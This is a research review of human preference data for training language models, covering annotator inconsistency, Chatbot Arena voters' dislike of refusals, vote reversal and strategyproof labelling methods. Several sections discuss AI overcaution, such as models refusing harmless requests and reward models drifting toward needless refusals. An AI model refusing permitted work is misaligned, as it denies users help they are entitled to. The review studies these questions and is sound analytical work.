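No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They found seven pairs and judged that the prompts in three of them were essentially the same request. Those three pairs were about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, how to reverse-engineer an app, and how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

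| Subject | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings that differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of annotators changed their rating of the app question by over 30 points, but the changes almost cancelled out, as label noise does. A similar share changed their ratings for the reactor, but the average fell by 15 points, which looks more like distortion.

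The reactor ratings are a mistake only if the two prompts are equivalent. One is about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the other is about how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator could reasonably see higher output as a more innocent purpose. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

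In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly more harmful. In about 8% of the ratings, the prompt they considered less harmful scored higher by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, but 6 to a more graphic request that mentioned the cat's injuries. Ghafouri and colleagues classify such reversals as non-attitudes, though a careless reading or a slip with the rating scale would produce the same numbers.

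### What filtering by consistency removes

Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. However, the paper's appendix supports smaller effects.

The researchers split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five annotators from each half and from the whole group, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, but a developer who filters out inconsistent annotators would see only the 17 changes. Some of those might occur with any smaller group, since so many prompts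 were borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many classifications changed when they removed a random half.

The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. The whole group's average lies about midway between them, so removing the inconsistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

A more serious problem is how the researchers measured consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

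$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of that annotator's ratings}}$$

A low ratio means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme similarly. But Li and colleagues built PluriHarms from prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should often rate prompts on the same theme very differently.

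An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 10 to everything else has a ratio of zero within the weapons theme, because the ratings there don't vary. Another annotator, who gives 90 to a bomb recipe and 10 to a question about storing a gun safely, and makes similar distinctions in every theme, has a ratio of about 1, the same as someone who answers at random. A filter based on the ratio would keep the first annotator, who reacts to the word "weapon", and remove the second, who considers what the user is asking for.

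This could also explain why the consistent half gave higher ratings, since people who condemn whole topics will tend to rate more prompts as harmful than people who make exceptions. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating, and they conclude that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. The correlation also means that the filter mostly removes permissive annotators. If their views are genuine, the filter makes the data look more cautious by excluding people who disagree.

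Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings as evidence of real differences between people. They found that an annotator's background and psychological traits help predict the ratings, though traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% including their combinations. They also report that predictions were significantly more accurate when tailored to individual annotators, which would be impossible if everyone had answered at random. However, some of this gain could come from stable habits in using the rating scale, as it did in Raj's work on PRISM.

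Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that usefully predicted inconsistency, so developers can't use such traits to screen out inconsistent annotators. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### Labelling the same pair twice

The best way to tell whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because they have no settled preference is to have the same people label the same pairs again. Most annotators whose tastes differ will repeat their earlier choices, while those with no preference will agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with someone else's.

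Let $p$ be the probability that a particular annotator chooses answer A on any one occasion. That annotator makes the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Averaging over all annotators and subtracting the rate at which two different annotators agree gives

$$\text{agreement with self} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The variance of $p$ is zero if all annotators have the same probability of choosing A, and largest if half always choose A and the other half always choose B. The table shows three groups that would look identical if each annotator labelled the pair only once.

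| Annotators | Agreement with others | Agreement with self |
|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 100% |
| Half choose A 89% of the time, half 11% | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% |

If Zhang and colleagues are right, annotators who see a divisive pair twice should usually make the same choice, especially when the responses differ only in length or format. Ghafouri and colleagues' explanation implies that annotators would repeat their choices much less often, particularly on unfamiliar questions of value. Neither study reports how often this happens in MultiPref or HelpSteer2. The closest evidence is from repeated items in PRISM, where most scores changed little, but too many of those items are greetings and other small talk to show whether annotators are as consistent on harder judgements.

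Annotators who remember their first rating of a pair can look more consistent than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend separating the two ratings by at least 20 other items, preferably in different sessions, and by one to two weeks in the most thorough studies. An annotator with firm preferences who reads too quickly, on the other hand, will look undecided. Repeating some pairs that have an obvious right answer helps to distinguish carelessness from the lack of a settled preference. An annotator who is consistent on the obvious pairs but not on the divisive ones is probably paying attention and has no settled preference.

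Measuring self-agreement is fairly cheap. Repeating 5% of the labels in a 10,000-label project adds 500 labels, which cost $250 at the 50 cents per label that Ghafouri and colleagues assume. If self-agreement is 80%, 500 repeats would measure it to within about four points, which is enough to tell settled preferences from random choices across a dataset. Individuals are harder to judge. With the 20 repeats per annotator they suggest, the margin of error is about 18 points, so a filter based on so few repeats would remove some people with stable views by chance.

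Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of an evaluation, which makes sense whether annotators disagree with each other or have no settled preference. The cause matters more when a developer wants to give users different answers according to their tastes, because this makes sense only if those tastes persist.

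## Chatbot Arena votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts and compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Developers use the votes to rank models and to train reward models. When one model refuses a request and the other complies, voters tend to choose the answer that complies, even if it violates a developer's safety policy.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found this pattern without looking for it. Their method lists how the paired answers in a dataset differ, then estimates which differences predict which answer was preferred, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for five features they had picked in advance. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems.

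### Measurable and expressed preferences

Labels can only show preferences about features that differ between the two answers. If both answers in every pair are polite, nobody can tell from the labels whether annotators value politeness. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs "measurable preferences" and the features that predict the labels "expressed preferences".

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both asked annotators to start a conversation about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM's labels can therefore show much more about what annotators think of refusals than Community Alignment's can. Which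 preferences the labels can measure depends only on the answers, so a developer can check for such gaps before paying for any labels.

The method has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract answer B's numbers from answer A's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to compress this difference into 32 features and to rebuild it from them. It sets most features to zero, so only about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
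3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "refuses user's request".
4. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. The correlation between its judgements and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. The researchers discard any feature whose fidelity is not statistically significant.
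5. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the label:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_j$ therefore gives the feature's effect when the answers are equally long.

About 20 of the 32 features pass the fidelity test in a typical dataset. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data, only about five passed.

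Movva and colleagues measured how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture by comparing predictions based on the features with those of a fine-tuned reward model. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features miss most of what the reward model could predict about Anthropic's labels.

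Some annotators in Community Alignment also wrote down why they chose an answer. An AI judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one feature active in the pair. The chance rate, measured with randomly chosen inactive features, was 33%. The feature descriptions seem to capture reasons that people recognise.

### Refusals on the Arena

The table shows five of the features that Movva and colleagues found in Arena data.

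| Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Explicit or erotic content instead of a refusal | +1 | 8% |
| No sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Refusal of the user's request | −31 | 16% |

The change in win rate compares pairs in which answer A has more of the feature with pairs in which B does. A change of −31 points therefore means that, at equal length, refusals win about 34.5% of votes and the answers they are paired with win 65.5%.

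Explicit refusals probably do even worse. An AI judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8% of pairs, about half the share that activates the refusal feature, so the feature must also cover milder reluctance. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated ethical refusals from those due to technical limits or missing information in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reports that Pasch found an ethical refusal cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%.

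Formatting may explain part of the 31 points. The regression controls for length but not for other features, and a refusal is usually a few sentences of plain text. Arena voters like headings and lists, so they may vote against some refusals partly because they have neither.

Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. In these pairs, one model correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the model that didn't refuse. The researchers conclude that many Arena votes are "misaligned". When they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, answers without sexual content still lost as often, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain those losses.

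The evidence that voters want unsafe content is less consistent than the evidence that they dislike refusals. Avoiding sexual role-play loses an answer 14 points, but producing explicit content instead of refusing gains it only one. "Unsafe" is also a broad term. All four examples in the paper's appendix are requests for fiction with sexual or otherwise distasteful content, and none are for help with a crime. Developers disagree about how much of such fiction a chatbot should write.

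### The same behaviour in other datasets

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an answer that engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing loses 14 points. An answer that fulfills a harmful request loses 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Chatbot Arena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers appear to have opposite preferences about refusals.

However, Anthropic's crowdworkers never voted for refusals. For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked them to provoke harmful answers and then choose the more harmful of the two. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic then trained a preference model to score the more harmful answer lower. An Arena voter and an Anthropic crowdworker could therefore choose the same answer, and the Arena data would record it as preferred and Anthropic's data as rejected. The 14 points show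 that the crowdworkers could recognise harm when asked to, but not which answer they would have liked to receive.

PRISM's annotators judged answers to their own messages, as Arena voters do, and they disliked non-answers too. An informative answer of several sentences scored 44 points higher than a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. On controversial topics, an answer lost 14 points if it declined to express an opinion and 8 if it asserted a definite one. The annotators seem to have wanted the model to discuss the subject without taking sides.

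Preferences about tone also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on the Arena and in a dataset of Reddit comments, but lower it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators dislike more than any other feature in the comparison.

Developers often combine such datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, but they did not train a model on a mixture. The formulas from the start of this report give a rough idea of what could happen. Suppose that refusals win 34.5% of the Arena pairs and 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs (14 points more than they lose), that the reward model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, and that the policy starts out refusing half the time.

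| Share of refusal pairs from HH-RLHF | Refusals that win | Reward gap in favour of refusal | Policy refuses, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | −0.64 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 45.8% | −0.17 | 15% |
| 70% | 50.3% | 0.01 | 52% |
| 100% | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |

In this example, the proportions of the mixture determine whether the model refuses, and a developer may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to safety. A real reward model would probably do better, because it also takes the prompt as input. It could learn to favour refusals of requests for criminal advice and to penalise refusals of requests for risqué stories.

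### An irrelevant topic that looks like a value

In Community Alignment, an answer that emphasises environmental sustainability loses 34 points. Indifference to the environment may not be the reason, though a developer who saw only this figure might conclude that it is. Of the annotators, 75% describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the pairs suggest another explanation.

One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The preferred answer suggested a black tuxedo, while the rejected one recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another user wanted help building a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The annotators probably chose the preferred answers because they dealt with the question. Community Alignment's method of collecting answers made such pairs common, because a model asked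 to express diverse values may produce an answer about the environment for almost any prompt.

Movva and colleagues' method embeds the answers without the prompt, so it cannot separate relevant mentions of sustainability from irrelevant ones, and someone has to read the pairs to do that. The same is true of refusals, because "I can't help with that" gets the same embedding whether the user asked how to build a bomb or how to bake bread.

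Irrelevance may not explain all of the 34 points either. The effect of sustainability varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, which would be odd if they had rejected these answers only for being off-topic. Whatever the cause, a reward model may learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant, such as in an answer about home insulation. The remedy is to collect pairs in which sustainability is relevant.

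### Preferences written as principles

Another method describes preferences in sentences from the start. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI annotator uses it to label answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from existing labels instead and look for a short constitution that lets an AI annotator reproduce as many of them as possible.

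A language model reads each preference pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. An AI annotator then applies every remaining principle to the data, and the algorithm ranks the principles by the number of labels each predicts correctly minus the number it gets wrong.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on data with known rules and on human labels they had reversed. On 324 held-out pairs with reversed labels, GPT-4o's choices matched the labels 34% of the time without a constitution and 61% with one. The method can therefore recover preferences that differ from the AI annotator's defaults, though far from perfectly.

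They also used it to look for biases. The table shows how often each of three principles predicted the label in pairs where it applied, with the share of such pairs in brackets.

| Principle: select the answer that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

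The last row agrees with Movva and colleagues' finding that PRISM's annotators favour a neutral tone. But a principle that predicts labels may not have influenced the annotators' decisions, and several constitutions can fit the same data equally well. Findeis and colleagues also wrote personal constitutions for two Arena users from only 9 and 12 votes, and tested them on those same votes. With so few votes, three principles could fit well by chance.

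Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both sets into one regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where all eight significant principles remained significant in the combined regression, while the number of significant autoencoder features fell from eight to four.

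On the Arena, the principles did not capture the preference for unsafe answers at all. This may be because Findeis and colleagues' algorithm by default discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs, and only 8.8% of Arena pairs contain an explicit refusal. The filter is meant to remove principles that are too specific to generalise, but it can also remove a rare preference that is very important for safety.

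### Weights for individual annotators

Community Alignment records who gave each label, and many annotators rated enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate personal preferences. They add an adjustment $\delta_a$ for annotator $a$ to the weight of a chosen feature:

$$P_a(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta_j + \delta_a) z_j + \gamma \ell\big)$$

As in Raj's method, estimates based on few labels stay close to the average. Raj's adjustments account only for how a person uses the rating scale, whereas $\delta_a$ can change which answer the model predicts a person will prefer.

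Annotators differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only the weight for this preference lets the developer know exactly what has changed. With 16 conversations from each annotator, the adjustment improved predictions slightly, by about 1.1% on AUROC.

Movva and colleagues recommend personalising harmless features such as formatting, but not political ones, because personalising those could lead users into echo chambers. A developer could then give some users paragraphs and others lists while applying the same refusal policy to everybody.

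### What the voters were trying to do

An Arena voter may reject a refusal because they wanted the story they asked for, because they were testing whether they could get round a model's safety training, or because they thought a model that answers is more capable than one that doesn't. The vote would be the same in each case. Movva and colleagues describe their features as correlates of people's choices and do not claim that the features caused those choices.

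Comparing datasets doesn't reveal why Arena users vote against refusals, because the datasets differ in several ways. The Arena's voters chose their own prompts and had no rubric, whereas Anthropic hired people and told them to provoke harmful answers. Different models wrote the answers, too. People who come to the Arena for forbidden content are more likely to submit risky prompts, so Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, model a user's decision to write a risky prompt together with the vote that follows.

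Kireyev comes closer to measuring the causal effect of refusals by using the randomness in chatbots' answers. A model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, so he compares what users do next. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and user population, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect. But a user who leaves after a refusal wouldn't necessarily have voted against it.

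Other experiments suggest that people dislike refusals even when the alternative is bad. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, though explaining a refusal made it more acceptable. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking a question. Participants liked full compliance best in both cases, and their assigned reason had little effect on their ratings. But they were playing a role, and the researchers could not check how seriously they took it.

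Voters may be objecting partly to how a model refuses. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants reacted less than half as negatively to partial compliance, which gives general information but no usable detail, as to a flat refusal. Yet the reward models in the study often scored partial compliance lowest of all refusal styles. A developer who compares only refusals with unsafe answers will not discover that people might accept something in between. An experiment that shows the same pairs to annotators with different assigned goals could separate the motives more directly.

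### Reversing the votes

Movva and colleagues corrected the Arena data by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. A small reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to score unsafe answers higher. After 1,000 swaps, the score rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

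The two Arena releases contained about 240,000 votes before the researchers filtered them, so a small share of the data had a large effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues similarly found that a few hundred biased pairs can make a reward model prefer lists. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. A single safety score also doesn't show whether the model had begun to favour refusals of harmless requests, as reward models did when Li and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF by rule.

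Reversing votes does more than remove a preference. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 pairs with a refusal, and the refusal wins 1,050 (35%). It wins only 50 of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusals and half of the other 2,000.

| Treatment of the 1,000 pairs | Refusals that win |
|---|---|
| Keep the votes | 35% |
| Delete the pairs | 50% |
| Reverse the votes | 65% |

In this example, deleting the pairs leaves a reward model with no preference, while reversing them trains it to prefer refusals as strongly as voters preferred compliance. Movva and colleagues report results only for reversal, so it's unclear how much of the improvement deletion would have achieved.

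They also recalculated the Arena's ranking of models with the 1,000 votes reversed. The ranking uses Elo ratings, in which a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. To gain 112 points against unchanged opponents, a model that had been winning half its comparisons would need about 16% of all its comparisons to change from losses to wins. Refusals must therefore have been concentrated in a few models, or each model must have had few votes left after filtering.

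### Whose wishes the labels record

Critics can object that the reversed labels no longer record what anybody preferred. A voter asked for a story, received one and chose it, but the corrected dataset labels the refusal as the preferred response. Calling the original vote "misaligned" assumes that the developer's policy is the right standard. In the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists "Whose preferences count?" among the questions that arise when people's preferences conflict.

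The developer can reply that a voter judges one answer to one request, but a reward model trained on that vote affects the answers given to every user, including children and people whom the content could hurt. Movva and colleagues also cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) as evidence that training on Arena data makes models less safe. A developer that publishes a safety policy can't let a self-selected group of visitors overrule it.

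This is a good reason not to train on the votes unchanged, but a weaker one for reversing them. Anthropic also reversed its crowdworkers' choices, but it had asked them to pick the more harmful answer, so the reversed labels still match their judgments. Arena voters were choosing the answer they preferred, so reversing their votes contradicts their judgments. This objection is even stronger for the ranking, because a reversed vote counts as a win that no voter awarded. A separate safety ranking would give readers the same information without altering the votes.

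A correction can also be more selective. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on feedback from real conversations, has an AI model check whether the user's request was harmful before deciding whether a refusal was justified. This check would let a developer keep votes against needless refusals, which are useful evidence that a model is overcautious. The developer would still need a definition of "harmful", but would apply it to each request instead of reversing whichever pairs score highest on one feature.

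Developers can also keep the votes unchanged as evidence of what users like and score safety separately. Ji and colleagues labeled the two separately, and OpenAI added written rules to a reward model trained on helpfulness. The developer's preference prevails when the two scores conflict, but the data still show what users wanted.

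## Whether annotators' goals and working conditions change their labels

Paid annotators, like Chatbot Arena's voters, may have their own goals, and they might misreport their preferences to steer the model. The evidence for this comes from mathematical proofs and experiments with a bargaining game. Whatever annotators' goals are, their instructions and pay might change what they notice. Controlled experiments support the claim about instructions, although most used tasks other than comparing chatbot answers. The strain of the work might also shift a whole workforce's judgements in the same direction, but this is so far a hypothesis.

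### When exaggeration pays

Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to annotators who care about how the finished model behaves. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns by annotator $i$'s own standards. A training method is strategyproof if, for every annotator and whatever labels the others give,

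$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi_{\text{honest}})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi_{\text{misreported}})\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{honest}}$ is the policy that results if annotator $i$ labels according to their true rewards, and $\pi_{\text{misreported}}$ is the policy that results if they label as though they had different rewards.

In one of the paper's examples, two annotators want different things from an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that one values only detail and the other only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The developer chooses the answer with the higher total reward.

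| Reward | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator who values detail, labelling honestly | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator who values warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Annotator who values detail, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| New total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The developer chooses A if the labels are honest. If the annotator who values detail pretends to dislike warmth, the developer chooses B, and that annotator's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the other's falls to zero. The pretence would be hard to spot because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator would choose B over A 68% of the time when pretending, compared with 56% when honest.

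A single annotator can do much more damage than this. In another example, one answer suits every annotator but one. The alternative is worth almost nothing to anyone, but it has a lot of some feature that no annotator cares about. If the dissenting annotator claims to value that feature highly, the developer chooses the alternative, which benefits the dissenter very little and deprives the others of nearly all the value they would have got from the first answer.

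Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two training methods are open to this kind of manipulation. One maximises the total reward across annotators, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator. Both estimate a separate reward function for each annotator, whereas ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels. The paper's general claim that existing methods are not strategyproof therefore goes further than this proof.

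In this theory, an honest annotator reports their own preferences, even when these conflict with the developer's policy. An annotator who likes answers with a US hotline number but marks them down because the policy forbids them is misreporting. A strategyproof method would therefore remove a reason to lie about one's preferences, but it would not make annotators apply the intended taxonomy.

### Replacing the total with a median

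Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that limits what an annotator can gain by exaggerating:

1. Estimate from each annotator's labels how much weight that person gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the median weight across annotators. The margins of error allow a range of possible medians.
3. Score every policy by the lowest reward it could earn within that range, and choose the policy with the highest score.

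Suppose three annotators give an assured tone weights of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.4. A developer who adds up the weights gets −0.2 and would train the model to avoid that tone. If the first annotator claims a weight of 2 instead, the total becomes 1.3 and the developer would train the model to use the tone. The median is −0.3 in both cases. The first annotator could change it only by claiming a weight below −0.3, which would not help someone who likes the tone.

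The median also ignores how strong a preference is when that preference is sincere. If the first annotator's true weight were 2, the median would still reflect the other two annotators' mild dislike of the tone. And if most annotators like the tone, the median will reflect that too.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method may, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average reward for $k$ annotators. With 40 annotators, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem that any strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must always follow the same voter. If that voter's favourite is worthless to everyone else, and everyone else's favourite is nearly as good for that voter, the group gets about $1/k$ of the best possible average reward.

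The median method avoids this limit by assuming that a policy can vary every feature independently. That is doubtful for text, because a longer answer usually contains more information and an answer can't be both blunt and gentle. The method is also only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels. The most an annotator can gain is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels per annotator, so halving this gain takes four times as many labels.

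Protecting against manipulation weakens the performance guarantee even when all annotators want the same thing. In that case, the bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. If the number of annotators doubles, each has to supply four times as many labels to keep the bound the same. These guarantees are theoretical, and the paper does not test the method on real annotators.

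### Why pooled labels may be harder to game

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result for ordinary RLHF. It compares a model trained on pooled labels with a lottery that picks one annotator at random for each request and returns the answer that person would choose. Each annotator's chance of being picked equals their share of the labels on that request. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained model serves every annotator exactly as well, on average, as the lottery would.

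If annotators always choose their favourite answer, nobody can gain by misreporting in such a lottery, because an annotator gets their favourite answer when they are drawn and their labels have no effect when someone else is. Economists call this rule a random dictatorship when each annotator has the same share of the labels on every request.

Unlike in the earlier example, pooled labels record votes but not their strength. An annotator who already chooses B every time cannot exaggerate further. Someone who slightly prefers B, and honestly chooses it 56% of the time, can still increase B's share of the labels by always choosing it. If this person gives a tenth of the labels on a pair, the increase is $0.1 \times 0.44$, or 4.4 percentage points.

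The result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, that the requests in training match those the model receives later, and that the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. It does not cover a policy trained with a small penalty coefficient, which follows the majority much more closely than those probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ordinary RLHF can reward misreporting because it implicitly ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many others it beats on each ballot. Both findings can be true, because a few dishonest labels can change which answer scores highest, and so change the output of a policy that always gives that answer.

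Random dictatorship cannot be gamed, but it may still serve people badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total reward, for instance when a few people care intensely about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices they examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers would have been worse off under this rule, and under ordinary RLHF, than with a model that chose at random.

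### Whether people steer the systems they train

In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, cite the episode as a reason to test whether ordinary people also behave differently when they know an AI is learning from them.

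Their experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants in the first experiment received 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01). The two groups treated higher offers alike.

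Participants received a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. Those in the training group saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. The picture may have made them feel watched, which could have made them stricter about fairness.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people training an AI rejected unfair offers even when only other people would encounter that AI, so they weren't simply hoping for better offers later. They continued to reject unfair offers after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. An annotator who moves between projects might similarly carry over the standards of an earlier one.

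The theory of strategic labelling assumes that annotators calculate what will benefit them, and these results don't show that they do. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. Accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected the low offers anyway, which suggests that they followed an intuition about fairness rather than working out what would benefit them. A strategyproof training method removes the gain from misreporting, so it may have little effect on people who aren't trying to gain anything.

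Rejecting a low offer also differs from labelling chatbot answers because the players had no written policy to follow and their choices affected their own earnings. Annotators are usually paid the same whichever answer they choose. It's also unclear which of the players' choices a developer should want. Someone who rejects $2 only when training an AI may be showing how they think an AI ought to behave, which is arguably what a preference label is for.

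### Clear rules and accuracy pay

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested written instructions and pay together on an image-labelling task. They borrowed the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a standard, such as a ban on driving at "excessive speed", which leaves the driver to judge. They randomly assigned 307 annotators to receive rules, incomplete rules or standards. Everyone received £4.50, and half of the groups could also earn a £3 bonus for accuracy.

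Annotators with rules were 14% more accurate than those with standards, while the bonus raised accuracy by 3%. The bonus was worth two-thirds of the basic pay, so clearer instructions were the cheaper way to improve the labels. Annotators also found the rules more helpful and reported trouble with fewer images. The group with both rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%.

Laux and colleagues suggest that annotators who have to judge hundreds of images by a vague standard, such as "violence", may replace it with a shortcut of their own, like counting every image of a bleeding person. The annotator who flags every mention of a weapon as "unsafe" is using a similar shortcut. A written rule leaves less room for such shortcuts, but following it takes time. The most accurate group spent 3.4 seconds on each image, 32% longer than the fastest group, which had standards and no bonus.

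If a developer pays a fixed rate per image, annotators who work at the speed of the most accurate group would earn about 24% less per hour than those who work at the speed of the fastest group. The developer would have to raise the rate by 32% to make up the difference. A piece rate can therefore encourage annotators to rely on whatever they can judge quickly, such as length or an assured tone, even if they understand the instructions.

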